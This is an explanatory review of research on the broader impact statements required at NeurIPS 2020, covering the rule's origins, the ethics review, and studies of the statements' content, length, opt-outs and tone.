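# Analyses of the NeurIPS 2020 broader impact statements

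## What NeurIPS asked of authors in 2020

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is a leading yearly conference on machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds programs which learn from data. In 2020 its organisers required authors, for the first time, to include in every paper a broader impact statement, a section on the ethical aspects of the work and its possible consequences for society, good and bad. The requirement lasted one year and applied to nearly 1,900 published papers.

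Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) closely read 300 of the statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, and a second team measured all 1,898. Later writers often cite these two studies for the claim that the statements were short, leaned positive and seldom offered concrete remedies. Whether it is fair to fault authors for what they left out depends on what the organisers asked them to include.

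### From submission to publication

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences instead of in journals, and conferences choose papers by peer review, in which other researchers read each submission and advise on whether to accept it. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to register an abstract by 27 May and upload the full paper, without their names, by 5 June. Area chairs, who each handled about 20 papers, first identified those very likely to be rejected, and senior area chairs checked their choices. Papers rejected at this stage received a "desk rejection" and did not go to reviewers. Each reviewer assessed four to six of the remaining papers in July and scored them from 1 to 10. Authors had a week in August to reply. After the reviewers discussed the papers, area chairs proposed decisions, and the senior area chairs and four program chairs settled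 them in September, according to NeurIPS's *AC & SAC Guidelines* (2020). The final versions of accepted papers, called camera-ready papers, were due by 22 October.

Any rule for NeurIPS authors in 2020 reached a good part of the field at once, including many people who had never had to write about ethics. Synced's *Google, Stanford, & MIT Top NeurIPS 2020 Accepted Papers List* (2020) reports 12,115 registered abstracts and 9,467 full submissions, 38 percent more than the year before. The chairs desk-rejected 11 percent of the submissions. NeurIPS's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives a final count of 1,898 accepted papers, or 20 percent of submissions. The general chair, Hugo Larochelle (2020), told the press that more than 20,000 people registered for the December meeting, which was held online because of the pandemic.

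### Where the idea came from

In *It's Time to Do Something*, first posted in March 2018, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) proposed that peer reviewers require papers and grant proposals to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". They argued that computer scientists habitually justify their research by its benefits and leave out its harms, and compared this to medical researchers reporting what a treatment cures and ignoring its side effects. They deliberately left "reasonable" loosely defined, but suggested as a first test that authors should address any relevant harm that had already received significant media coverage. Someone presenting a new blockchain system, for instance, would have to discuss its energy use.

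They wanted authors to support each claimed impact with references and to describe further research or policy that could offset the harms. They thought conferences should publish a paper even if its harms still outweighed its benefits, but they also wanted the profession to hold researchers to account for repeatedly choosing such projects. They were stricter about grant proposals because they thought nobody has a claim to public money for work that hurts the public.

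Hecht and colleagues argued that researchers already predict how others will use their work whenever they promise a benefit, despite the objection that such uses cannot be foreseen. They added that some harms were plain well in advance, since anyone could see years ago that self-driving vehicles might put drivers out of work. They expected some authors to paste in boilerplate, but thought even that would be better than saying nothing. This low standard is relevant to later criticism of the statements NeurIPS received. Hecht's larger hope, he told Quartz in *Computer scientists will enforce rules for AI ethics*, was that repeatedly having to disclose harms would influence what people chose to work on.

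The NeurIPS organisers explained that, as the field's influence on society grows, researchers should consider beneficial applications and also "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" (quoted in Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021, *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*). In the call for papers, the program chairs spoke of providing "a balanced perspective". The organisers of the AI Broader Impacts Workshop (2020), held at that year's conference, traced the requirement to growing concern about harmful research, some of it published at NeurIPS.

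These reasons leave the purpose somewhat open. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist and co-author of the study of 300 statements, looked for the organisers' intentions and reported four in *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment* (2020): to give researchers practice in ethical reflection, to make the reporting of research more balanced, to help authors find follow-up work that might reduce harms, and to collect data on how researchers respond to an ethics prompt. She could not tell whether the organisers valued reflection for its own sake or wanted disclosure so that others could judge which technologies to pursue. The difference affects how to judge the results, because an author who thought hard for an afternoon and wrote three sentences would have reflected seriously but given others little to go on.

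Researchers disagreed about the rule from the start. Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute in Toronto complained that it would "lead to trivialization of important issues" (VentureBeat, *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts*, 2020). He wanted to leave such questions to researchers who specialise in ethics or social impact. Deborah Raji, then at the AI Now Institute, called that a misunderstanding of a researcher's responsibility. Joe Redmon, who created a widely used system for detecting objects in images, said he had given up computer vision research because of its possible dangers.

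### The rules for authors

The call for papers set out the requirement in two sentences. Authors had to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work", covering ethical aspects and future societal consequences, and "take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes". The statement did not count towards the eight-page content limit, and the chairs set no minimum or maximum length for it, so lack of space cannot explain why most statements were short.

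The broader impact section was compulsory, but NeurIPS's *FAQ for Authors* (2020) allowed authors to write that a discussion of broader impact was "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application. The chairs supplied a sentence for this purpose: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." Using it was therefore not in itself an evasion, although a given paper may not have qualified for the exemption.

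The chairs gave everyone else an outline for the statement, which named a potential positive impact, then a possible negative consequence and the reason for it, and then cautioned about what might happen if the system failed. For further help they linked to the paper by Hecht and colleagues, a blog post by Hecht, a guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and one earlier NeurIPS paper with a suitable closing section. The guide was the most practical of these. Nanayakkara and colleagues say it contained guiding questions, several example statements and an "Impact Stack" for thinking through the layers of a technology's effects. But it was unofficial, and authors had to follow the link to see it.

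The chairs did not ask authors, in either the call or the FAQ, to propose ways to reduce the harms they identified. Hecht and colleagues had recommended this, and the chairs pointed to the recommendation without adopting it. The chairs also did not adopt the group's demand for supporting references. A statement with one benefit, one risk and no proposal for reducing the risk met the rules as written.

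The organisers' messages also shifted. Soon after the call came out, Michael Littman, the communications chair, told VentureBeat that the statements would appear only in camera-ready papers, so as not to compromise anonymous review. The FAQ, however, instructed authors to include them in the submission. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to NeurIPS that year. Respondents were confused about how the statements would be assessed and wanted examples to work from, and the majority had spent less than two hours on theirs. Some dismissed the task as a "bureaucratic constraint", and some theorists found it speculative because their work was so far from any use. The sample is too small to represent everyone who wrote the 9,467 papers, but the organisers' documents make the respondents' confusion easy to understand.

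### The contrast with grant applications

The term "broader impacts" was already used in research funding, with a different meaning. The US National Science Foundation judges grant applications on "intellectual merit" and on "broader impacts", by which it means contributions to "societally relevant outcomes". Funders in Britain and the European Union have asked for similar material. Applicants could mention harms too, but Prunkl and colleagues point out that the funders' wording concentrates on public benefit and gives little incentive to do so. NeurIPS explicitly asked authors to discuss both benefits and harms.

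Grant applicants also write their statements earlier, before the research begins, when they can still change the plan. By the time NeurIPS authors write theirs, the work is finished, and they can at most change how they present or release it, or what they do next.

Researchers who are asked about the risks of their work may not give informative answers. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British research council asked nanoscience applicants to list any potential environmental, health or societal impacts of their projects, along with ethical concerns. Very few applicants addressed environmental impacts and none addressed future societal ones; most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, they said they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines. NeurIPS asked thousands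 of authors a similar question and gave them little more help.

### Whether ethics could sink a paper

The chairs promised in the FAQ not to reject a submission solely because of its broader impact section. They warned in the call that, regardless of scientific quality, "a submission may be rejected for ethical considerations". Their examples were methods, applications or data that reinforce unfair bias or have harm as a primary purpose. Nanayakkara and colleagues think the two passages conflict and are likely to cause confusion.

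One can reconcile them if objectionable research could get a paper rejected but a poor statement could not. The review form in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) roughly fits this reading. In question 11, reviewers marked "yes", "no" or "only partially" for whether the authors had "adequately addressed" broader impact, including negative implications. In question 12, they said whether the submission itself raised ethical concerns, and the chairs told them to keep their overall score independent of that answer. The chairs gave no such instruction for question 11 and did not explain what would follow from a "no".

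Hullman also noted that a frank statement could lead to a paper's rejection by drawing attention to a danger the reviewer would otherwise have missed. The reviewer would flag the paper, ethics specialists would look at it, and the chairs would reject it. Formally, the chairs would have rejected the research and kept their promise about the statement, but the author would have done better to keep quiet. Nobody has shown how often this happened, if it ever did. The possibility still gave authors a reason for caution if they knew more about the risks of their work than their reviewers did.

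Papers went to ethics review if a reviewer flagged an ethical concern, the area chair shared it, and the technical reviews were strong. The pool of 22 ethics reviewers had expertise in fields such as AI policy and fairness. They reviewed thirteen papers, about one submission in 730. The chairs rejected four and conditionally accepted seven, requiring some authors to discuss risks and mitigations more clearly in the impact section and others to make changes such as removing a problematic dataset. Prunkl and colleagues report these figures, and they match the program chairs' account, which Hullman quotes. That account gives no outcome for the other two papers. The total of thirteen does not measure how many submissions raised ethical problems, because flagged papers with weak technical reviews never reached the ethics reviewers.

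In 2020, NeurIPS could reject a paper solely on ethical grounds. The call explicitly reserved that power, and the chairs reported that four papers with strong technical reviews were "rejected because of ethical considerations". Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, mistakenly write that this became possible only in 2021. They probably read the FAQ's promise not to reject papers solely because of their impact statements as a promise about ethics in general. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, describe the 2020 review as a pilot. They report that in 2021, unlike in 2020, ethics reviewers saw flagged papers regardless of their chances of acceptance.

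It is less clear what standard the chairs applied to the four papers. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who quoted the same figures in *The Ethics Board* (2021), said he could not tell from outside the process. He considered a breach of professional ethics or biased data legitimate grounds for rejection, but saw only a fine line between rejecting papers for those reasons and rejecting them because one dislikes their questions or results.

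About 9 percent of submissions had no impact section, which on the full count would be some 850 papers, and the chairs rejected none of them for omitting it. They required the section only in the camera-ready paper. Both large studies used these published versions, so their material may include statements that authors added or rewrote after their papers were accepted.

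## What authors wrote: a close reading of 300 statements

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos studied what consequences authors described and how they described them. They used thematic analysis, in which researchers read texts, group passages into recurring themes and revise the groups as they go. This method suits their question because nobody knew in advance what machine-learning researchers would write, but it gives weaker support to claims about how common each theme was.

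### How the study worked

Nanayakkara and colleagues began by randomly ordering the 1,899 papers then on the conference website. (*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) reports that one paper later disappeared from the site, which is why other counts give 1,898.) A script copied the text between the "Broader Impact" heading and the acknowledgements or references, and the team copied it by hand where the script failed.

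Priyanka Nanayakkara, the first author, read the statements in that order. She pulled out passages, placed each with similar ones or started a new group, and kept asking whether to split or rearrange the groups. She also wrote memos to define each theme. All three authors met periodically to check whether the passages fit their groups. After 300 statements, they were finding little new, so they stopped. They then went back over all 300 to count selected themes.

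Because the order was random, the 300 amount to a random sample of about 16 percent of the published statements. By the standard calculation, a theme that appears in 24 percent of the sample probably appears in 20 to 28 percent of all published statements, so chance error is modest. Judgement is a larger source of uncertainty. One person did most of the coding, and the paper reports no figure for how often a second reader would have agreed with her. Many thematic analysts omit this figure because they aim to map the range of what people say, but it matters when themes are reported as percentages. The sample also covers only accepted papers, and statements in rejected papers may have been different.

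### How authors presented consequences

The team sorted the statements along five dimensions, including valence and orientation. Valence is whether an author presents a consequence as positive or negative. Orientation is whether the consequence concerns society or the technology itself. For instance, a more robust system is a technical consequence, and fewer accidents in the self-driving cars that use it are a societal one. Authors who claimed a technical benefit did not always claim a societal one.

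The statements varied widely in how specific they were. Coston and colleagues discussed in detail how their method could affect parole decisions, while Perrot and colleagues wrote one general sentence naming psychophysics and crowdsourcing as areas of application. Some authors wrote that they could say little about the effects on society because these depended entirely on how others used the work.

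The team used the category "uncertainty" for warnings that a method might fail if its assumptions did not hold, or that nobody could predict its behaviour in the real world. Mate and colleagues, whose algorithm helps plan public health interventions, warned that it could give a wrong recommendation if a health worker entered data incorrectly. Most such warnings were technical and said little about the people a failure might hurt.

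The fifth dimension, composition, is how a statement combines the other four. Several patterns recurred:

- **Benefits only.** Some authors left out harms without comment, and others denied that there were any. "Our work does not have any negative societal impacts," wrote Wu and colleagues, who had proposed a way of growing neural networks.
- **A closing caveat.** Zhou and colleagues described the benefits of their work and then added that "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities".
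- **Misuse by a malicious actor.** Scialom and colleagues, who work on text generation, warned that "malicious actors can use the same technology to build tools detrimental to society", such as fake news.
- **No foreseeable consequence.** Emek and colleagues wrote that their paper "presents theoretical work without any foreseeable societal consequence". Its subject was how to set prices, so a reader might have expected at least a sentence about buyers.

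Other authors played down their own contribution. Biggs and colleagues, who reconstruct three-dimensional human bodies from images, argued that their work was unlikely to make misuse easier because it improved an existing capability rather than creating a radically new one. That may well be true of their paper, but most research improves on something that already exists. If every author reasons this way, nobody has to discuss the combined effect of those improvements.

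Before the conference, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford had noticed similar habits in 35 accepted papers that their authors had already posted online. Their paper, *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020), gives themes and quotations but no counts, and cautions that some authors may have revised their statements before publication.

Boyarskaya and colleagues worried most about whom the authors left out. Some authors took "benefits" to mean benefits to companies or governments, and "harms" to mean war, mass disaster or obstacles to deploying the technology. Some assumed that only users could have bad intentions. Others used the statement to promote their work, or cited unrelated benefits to argue that they outweighed a harm. Boyarskaya and colleagues also challenged the idea that a general-purpose algorithm is neutral until somebody applies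 it. For example, developers first built sentiment classifiers, which judge whether a text is positive or negative, to assess product reviews, and people later used them to predict suicidal intent.

Boyarskaya and colleagues also praised authors who admitted the limits of their foresight or considered how a remedy might itself go wrong. Sharma and Kaul named a particular group who might suffer, the people paid through crowdsourcing sites to review and label data. Boyarskaya and colleagues quote a statement by Hu and colleagues as both a bad and a good example. They fault it for blaming harm on engineers who might deliberately misuse the algorithm, and praise it for considering researchers, engineers and society in turn. Rating that statement simply as good or bad would leave out one of these judgments.

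### What the statements were about

Nanayakkara and colleagues counted eleven types of impact. A statement could fall under several of them.

| Type of impact | Share of the 300 statements | Main orientation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency | 30% | Technical |
| Bias and fairness | 24% | Both |
| Robustness and reliability | 21.3% | Technical |
| Privacy | 19.3% | Societal |
| Generalisability (working across more data or tasks) | 15.3% | Technical |
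| Accuracy | 12.7% | Technical |
| Interpretability | 10.3% | Not stated |
| Environment | 10% | Societal |
| Labour | 6.3% | Societal |
| Media, chiefly misinformation | 6% | Societal |
| Democratisation (wider access to technology) | 5.7% | Both |

The most common theme was efficiency, a technical virtue that machine-learning researchers promote in their papers anyway. Some authors connected it to something outside the field, such as cheaper parcel delivery by drone or lower energy use. Others seemed to take its value for granted. Brennan and colleagues, for example, hoped to make a method "more tractable, efficient, and broadly applicable" but did not link this to any particular result for society.

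These percentages include both the benefits and the harms that authors mentioned. Under privacy, Chao and colleagues wrote that their work could let people run models on their own devices and keep their data there, while Lee and colleagues feared that cheaper devices could worsen surveillance. The environment count likewise includes authors who expected their work to save energy. As an example of concern about harm from energy use, Nanayakkara and colleagues quote a statement that a method's carbon footprint "remains low compared to many deep approaches". The quoted words are closer to reassurance, and a second coder might have classified the statement differently.

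The word "bias" has a statistical meaning as well as a social one. Spence warned that genetic risk scores are more accurate for people of European ancestry, because most of the underlying studies enrolled such people, and that this could widen health disparities. Liu and Gleich wrote about reducing statistical bias in measurements of how an intervention works across a network. The team counted both as bias, and in some statements they could not tell which meaning the author intended. The share of authors who discussed discrimination is therefore probably below 24 percent.

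In 9 percent of statements, authors said or implied that their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. In 10 percent, authors called their work theoretical but still described possible or indirect consequences. Tang, Ho and Liu, for example, thought their results could help design tools that stop people's online activity from leaking private information. Some authors in the 9 percent ruled out only direct harms and went on to discuss benefits, and some outside it declined the task without mentioning theory, so the figure does not measure how many authors declined.

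Almost two-thirds of the statements (64.3 percent) referred to somebody the work might affect. This count included references as specific as "people with language deficits like aphasia" and as broad as a whole field, such as healthcare, as well as references to other researchers. Only 10.3 percent of the statements addressed when the effects might occur, and these rarely did more than distinguish immediate effects from later ones.

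### Remedies and who should carry them out

Some authors suggested ways to prevent or reduce harms, although the chairs had not asked for them. The most common suggestions, found in 20.7 percent of statements, were about using AI safely or effectively. Authors advised practitioners to check whether a model's assumptions were realistic, wanted a person to review its outputs, or called for ways to detect deepfakes. Recommendations on fairness appeared in 6.3 percent of statements, on privacy in 5.3 percent, and on reducing environmental impact in 1 percent (three statements).

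Authors discussed the environment and bias much more often than they recommended ways to address them. Thirty statements discussed the environment and three recommended reducing the damage; 72 discussed bias and 19 made recommendations on fairness. Part of the gap is reasonable, because an author who expects their work to save energy has no environmental harm to mitigate.

Nanayakkara and colleagues do not report how many statements made recommendations, but their figures on responsibility allow an estimate. In 24 percent of statements, authors named or implied who should act, whether practitioners, companies, policymakers, other researchers or occasionally themselves. In another 7.3 percent, they made recommendations without saying who should carry them out. If the two groups do not overlap, and every statement in the first group also made a recommendation, about 31 percent of statements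 would have contained one. This estimate is compatible with the four counts of recommendations, which add up to 100 statements if none is counted twice.

The team did not code for whether these remedies were concrete, so the number that were is unknown. Their examples include both concrete and vague remedies. Shan, Li and Oliva recommended running their model locally to protect privacy, which a user could do the same day. Liao and colleagues said it was important to consider "fairness and nondiscrimination" in future, without committing anyone to act. The common claim that authors seldom offered concrete remedies may be right, but it is based on an impression from such examples.

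### Whether the statements leaned positive

Nanayakkara and colleagues report that some statements mixed benefits and harms, some leaned heavily towards benefits, and some gave only benefits. They do not give counts for valence either.

Later writers have tended to drop the "some". Abeba Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), summarises the study as observing that the statements "leaned towards positive consequences", often with only a brief mention of negative ones. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) cites the study for the claim that such statements "often fail to address negative societal consequences". Both summaries apply to the statements in general a pattern that the team found in some of them. The general description could still be accurate, but it needs evidence beyond the close reading. Ashurst and colleagues looked for such evidence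 by automatically counting positive and negative words.

*Adversarial for Good?* (2021) reports a hand count of statements from one area of the conference, adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks on learning systems and defences against them. At least two people coded each paper and settled disagreements by discussion. Of 88 statements, 45 discussed a negative impact. Security was the most common concern, and only 13 statements mentioned another kind of societal harm. In 58 of the 88, authors mainly restated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work.

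People who study attacks presumably find it easier than most to imagine misuse, so the share of statements that mentioned harms may be lower than half across NeurIPS as a whole. But 62 of the 88 statements also treated resistance to attack as good in itself, whatever the system was for. Authors who believe that will see little to warn about in a better defence, so the share elsewhere could also be higher. The figure therefore cannot replace the missing count across all subjects, but it does show that omitting harms altogether was common in this field.

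### How the researchers read their own results

Nanayakkara and colleagues drew a milder conclusion than most people who cite them. They wrote that authors "in aggregate" had discussed "a fairly wide range of consequences", including ideas for mitigation. The words "in aggregate" are important because a typical author discussed one or two types of impact. The eleven counts in the table add up to 483, or about 1.6 types per statement.

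They compared their findings with an early version of *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* by Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), which found that papers discussed societal benefits or harms openly only "extremely rarely". Birhane's team read 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, before the requirement existed. In the published version, 15 percent of the papers gave some justification for how the project related to a societal need. One paper discussed possible negative effects, another mentioned them, and the other 98 did neither. These judgements are better supported than the counts from the 300 statements because pairs of annotators independently coded 40 percent of the papers. Their agreement was 0.60 on societal need and 0.79 on negative effects, on a scale where 1 is perfect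 agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Nanayakkara and colleagues took the contrast to suggest that the requirement "helps address an otherwise overlooked area". The comparison is loose, because Birhane and colleagues chose famous papers and read their abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, whereas the NeurIPS statements come from a random selection of papers and from a section the conference required on societal consequences. Still, the increase from two papers in a hundred to about half, even in a single subfield, is too large to put down to the choice of papers, so the rule got authors to write about harms they would otherwise have passed over.

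Nanayakkara and colleagues could not tell whether writing the statements had led authors to examine their own values, though they saw the field's values in the frequent praise of efficiency and robustness. Most authors described the effects of finished work, which suggested that they wrote the section last. The team also considered whether the exercise could reduce negligence, which the philosopher Heather Douglas defines as failing to foresee and mitigate an unreasonable risk. They noted that this assumes computer scientists can recognise such risks without new skills or outside help.

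Jessica Hullman has since become more critical. In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), she wrote that many of the statements she had studied with Nanayakkara were "fairly vacuous", using buzzwords such as privacy or fairness but engaging little with existing research. She proposed that authors discuss impacts alongside related work and cite critics who had already considered them. When a commenter said that her research had shown the statements did not work, she replied that it "didn't exactly conclude" that, though she doubted the exercise was useful. The team never counted vacuous statements, so "many" is her own impression from working on this study and a later one of the 2021 papers.

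## Length, opt-outs and tone across all 1,898 statements

Carolyn Ashurst, Emmie Hine, Paul Sedille and Alexis Carlier collected every statement published at NeurIPS 2020 and measured features that Nanayakkara's team had described from a sample. Their figures, which have no sampling error, are precise for length and reasonably good for how many authors opted out. They are much weaker for tone, because word counts don't show what an author meant.

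### How they built the dataset

Ashurst and colleagues downloaded the accepted papers from the conference website, converted them to a format a program can search, and extracted each paper's title and impact statement. The program chairs supplied the subject areas authors chose at submission. The team added the authors' institutions and labelled each by country and as academic or industrial. They released the dataset and code with their paper, whose final version appeared in 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

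University researchers alone wrote 61 percent of the papers, company researchers alone 6 percent, and mixed teams 32 percent. Two-thirds of the papers had at least one author in North America, while only ten had one in South America and three in Africa. Google staff contributed to 13 percent of the papers. The statements therefore come from a fairly narrow set of places and employers, and the habits of one large laboratory could affect the totals.

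### Length and opt-outs

The mean length was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable", and the longest had 4,337 words.

The average statement was 169 words long, nearly as long as the 191-word ethics section in the paper that the chairs gave authors as an example. The statements were short compared with eight pages of technical content, but that alone does not show that authors ignored their instructions.

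The team counted opt-outs, meaning statements that in effect decline the task. They assumed that anything over 60 words was an attempt to write a statement, and labelled the 361 shorter statements by hand. They classed 185 as opt-outs, 10 percent of all statements, and the other 176 as attempts.

They found 74 of the short statements ambiguous. One came from a paper by Vrettos Moulos on how to divide attempts among options with unknown rewards. The statement, reprinted in Stanford HCI's *AI Broader Impact Statements*, traces the problem back to 1933 and concludes that the work should have no new impacts "that are not well understood by now". A reader could take this as an opt-out or as a brief answer. Other authors implied that a statement did not apply to them and then mentioned real-world applications.

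The team counted 45 of the 74 as opt-outs. The total would have been 140 (7 percent) if they had counted none and 214 (11 percent) if they had counted all, so these decisions matter little. The 60-word threshold is a bigger concern, because an author can easily write a hundred words explaining why there is nothing to discuss. The true share of authors who declined may be somewhat above 10 percent.

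Opt-outs and length both varied a good deal by field:

| Subject area | Papers | Opt-outs | Mean length in words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

Theory and Optimization together made up 17 percent of the papers but more than two-fifths of the opt-outs. Many of these authors presumably used the exemption for very theoretical work. More surprisingly, three-quarters of the authors in Theory wrote something anyway.

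Opt-outs explain only part of the difference in length between fields. The team's averages imply that an opt-out had roughly 30 words. If the opt-outs in Theory were typical, the remaining Theory statements averaged about 145 words and were still much shorter than those in Applications.

The statements in the 35 papers on natural language processing, which deals with human language, averaged 340 words, about twice the mean of 166 for computer vision. Most of that difference comes from the 4,337-word statement in the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, a large language model. Without it, the mean for the other 34 language papers is about 223 words, which is still about a third more than for computer vision. Excluding the GPT-3 paper also lowers the mean for Applications from 203 words to about 188, but lowers the mean for the whole conference by only two words.

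Statements averaged 182 words for papers whose authors all worked in the United States and 135 words for papers from Chinese institutions. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that fluency in English, national attitudes to ethics and the ethics programmes of American companies may all have contributed. The last explanation is the least convincing, since statements from companies and universities differed little in length. The comparison also does not control for subject. If Chinese teams published more in fields where statements were generally shorter, that would explain part of the gap.

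These figures describe published papers. The only figures for submissions come from the program chairs, whom Nanayakkara and colleagues quote. Nine percent of submissions had no impact section, and most of the rest had one of "about 100 words". The published statements were therefore probably longer. Authors may have expanded them after acceptance, or the accepted papers may have had longer statements from the start. Only a comparison of the submitted and published versions of the same papers could settle this. The 9 percent omitted the section when they submitted, whereas the 10 percent who opted out included it in the published paper but used it to decline the task.

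### Positive and negative words

Ashurst and colleagues measured valence by counting synonyms of "positive", "negative", "strength" and "limitation", excluding negated uses. They compiled a list of synonyms for each word using WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.

| Word list | Share of statements using the list | Mean uses per statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 90% | 4.6 |
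| Negative | 80% | 3.6 |
| Strength | 60% | 1.3 |
| Limitation | 37% | 0.6 |

Authors used about eight negative words for every ten positive ones. They mentioned strengths twice as often as limitations, but used words for either much less often than positive or negative words. The percentages imply that between 10 and 20 percent of statements contained a positive word and no negative one.

The team call these counts a "crude proxy". Suppose, for example, that the developers of a medical program write: "Doctors could catch sepsis hours earlier. We used records from one city, so the program may overlook the disease in patients from elsewhere, and some of them could die." This statement describes a large benefit, a specific weakness and a fatal harm, but it scores zero if the lists contain words such as "beneficial", "harmful", "advantage" and "drawback". The sentence "Like any technology, our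 method could have positive and negative effects" scores one positive and one negative without describing any specific effect.

The word counts can err in either direction. Ashurst and colleagues point out that authors who mention a use in healthcare probably mean it as a benefit, even if they use no positive word, so the counts may understate the lean towards benefits. Negative words can also describe benefits, as in "Our method reduces harmful bias", where the negative word is not negated. The chairs' guidance may also have raised both counts. It offered an outline containing the phrases "potential positive impact" and "negative consequences", so any statement that copied the outline matched both word lists, regardless of what came next.

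The lists must also include many words besides "positive" and "negative", because the average statement had about eight words from them, or one word in every 21. The paper does not print the lists, so readers cannot judge how many of these words expressed an opinion about the research.

Four statements in five contained negative language, and the lean towards positive language was modest, so these results don't show that authors were rarely critical of their work. But probably fewer than 80 percent of authors discussed a harm. In the hand count of 88 statements on adversarial machine learning, only about half discussed a negative impact, although researchers in that field regularly write about attacks. The low count for limitations is the strongest evidence that authors were rarely critical, but authors often discuss limitations in the body of a paper, which the team did not search.

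Word counts also cannot show whether a criticism is serious. In one statement reprinted by Stanford HCI, the developers of an image-editing method worried that people would pass off its output as real photographs. They ran an existing detector on their own images, which caught more than 90 percent of them on average, but warned that detection gets worse when somebody compresses or rescans an image. A word count would not distinguish this test from vague sentences about misuse of the same length. Stanford HCI reprints the statements to demonstrate LLooM, a tool that checks each text against a written question, such as whether it discusses job losses from automation. Asking whether the author examines a specific harm would come closer to measuring criticism, though people would still have to check the tool's answers.

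### Why authors wrote so little about harms

The statements alone cannot show why authors wrote what they did. The survey by Abuhamad and Rheault offers more direct evidence, but its 50 respondents were recruited through Slack channels, email lists and social media. They chose to take part, so they may have had stronger views than most. Only 37 of them (74 percent) had submitted to NeurIPS that year, and in this group one person's answer changes a result by almost three percentage points.

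The survey best supports the explanation that authors had little to gain from a longer statement. More than three-quarters of submitters believed that the statements had not counted at all in the decision on their paper, a reasonable belief given the chairs' promise about rejections. Most submitters who spent less than an hour on their statement had their papers accepted. Prunkl and colleagues had predicted that authors facing a deadline would put their effort into the paper rather than the statement.

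Lack of time is a less convincing explanation, although most submitters spent under two hours on the task. Almost half said they had not found it challenging, and 43 percent were confident that their statement met the requirement. This suggests that many spent little time on it because they thought, perhaps correctly, that nobody expected more.

Authors also did not know what the chairs wanted. Almost 90 percent of the submitters thought it was unclear how reviewers would judge the statements, and 92 percent of respondents said examples would have helped them most. The published statements suggest similar confusion. Ashurst and colleagues found that some authors discussed only effects on their own technical field, only new effects, or only effects within about six months. Some wrote about reproducibility, which is a separate issue from impact. The researchers think some authors may have confused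 the task with the impact sections of grant applications, which concentrate on benefits. That would explain why the statements lean positive, but the researchers have no direct evidence that authors confused the two.

Theorists may have struggled mainly because the task was speculative. One survey respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Authors in Theory and Optimization opted out most and wrote least, which supports this explanation. But it does not explain short statements in computer vision, where applications such as surveillance are easy to imagine.

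Prunkl and colleagues also expected employers and peers to pressure researchers to stress benefits. Company papers had a lower opt-out rate than university papers (7 percent against 11), but the company figure is based on only eight opt-outs, and a company can encourage its staff to write a statement while discouraging them from mentioning serious risks. Ashurst and colleagues report word counts only for the conference as a whole. Comparing the tone of company and university statements would be a better test of the prediction, and their public dataset makes this possible.

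### Predicted risks and benefits

Ashurst and colleagues judged the requirement against the risks and benefits that Prunkl and colleagues had predicted. Carolyn Ashurst co-wrote that earlier paper and the unofficial guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI, so she was partly assessing her own predictions and the results of her own advice. She also helped organise the conference workshop on the statements. In the workshop's announcement, *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues (2020) wrote that existing research norms "have failed to address the impacts of AI research". These connections are a reason to look carefully at how the team interpreted the counts, but not to doubt the counts themselves, which anyone can check.

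Prunkl and colleagues predicted six risks, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Predicted risk | Evidence from 2020 |
| --- | --- |
| Poor quality: uninformative, biased or speculative statements | Some authors ignored harms or wrote only about technical effects |
| Trivialisation: authors come to think that a paragraph can settle ethical questions | Many very short statements, some of which the exemption allowed |
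| Negative attitudes to the task | Complaints in the survey, including "one more burden" |
| False sense of security about a technology | None |
| Unintended signals, such as that ethics is an afterthought | None |
| Polarisation of researchers | A split in the survey over the term "broader impact", with 56 percent against it |

Ashurst and colleagues found evidence of poor quality and trivialisation in the statements. The evidence of poor quality is fairly good, although it depends more on the close reading than on the statements' length. The evidence of trivialisation is weak, because a theorist who writes "Not applicable" may take ethics seriously and have nothing to add. The split in the survey is also weak evidence of polarisation. Prunkl and colleagues had worried about division along political or institutional lines, but opinion divided in much the same way among academics and industry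 researchers.

They had also predicted four benefits: earlier anticipation of harms, action to prevent them, more reflection by researchers, and better coordination within the field and with outside experts. Ashurst and colleagues report evidence for the last two. They count the 90 percent of authors who did not opt out as having taken the chance to reflect, which is generous because some wrote only a sentence or two. The GPT-3 paper is a stronger example, since its statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of its authors had worked mainly on those questions. The statement shows how much the format allowed, but it is a poor guide to what most authors could have done because few research teams can assign people to such work.

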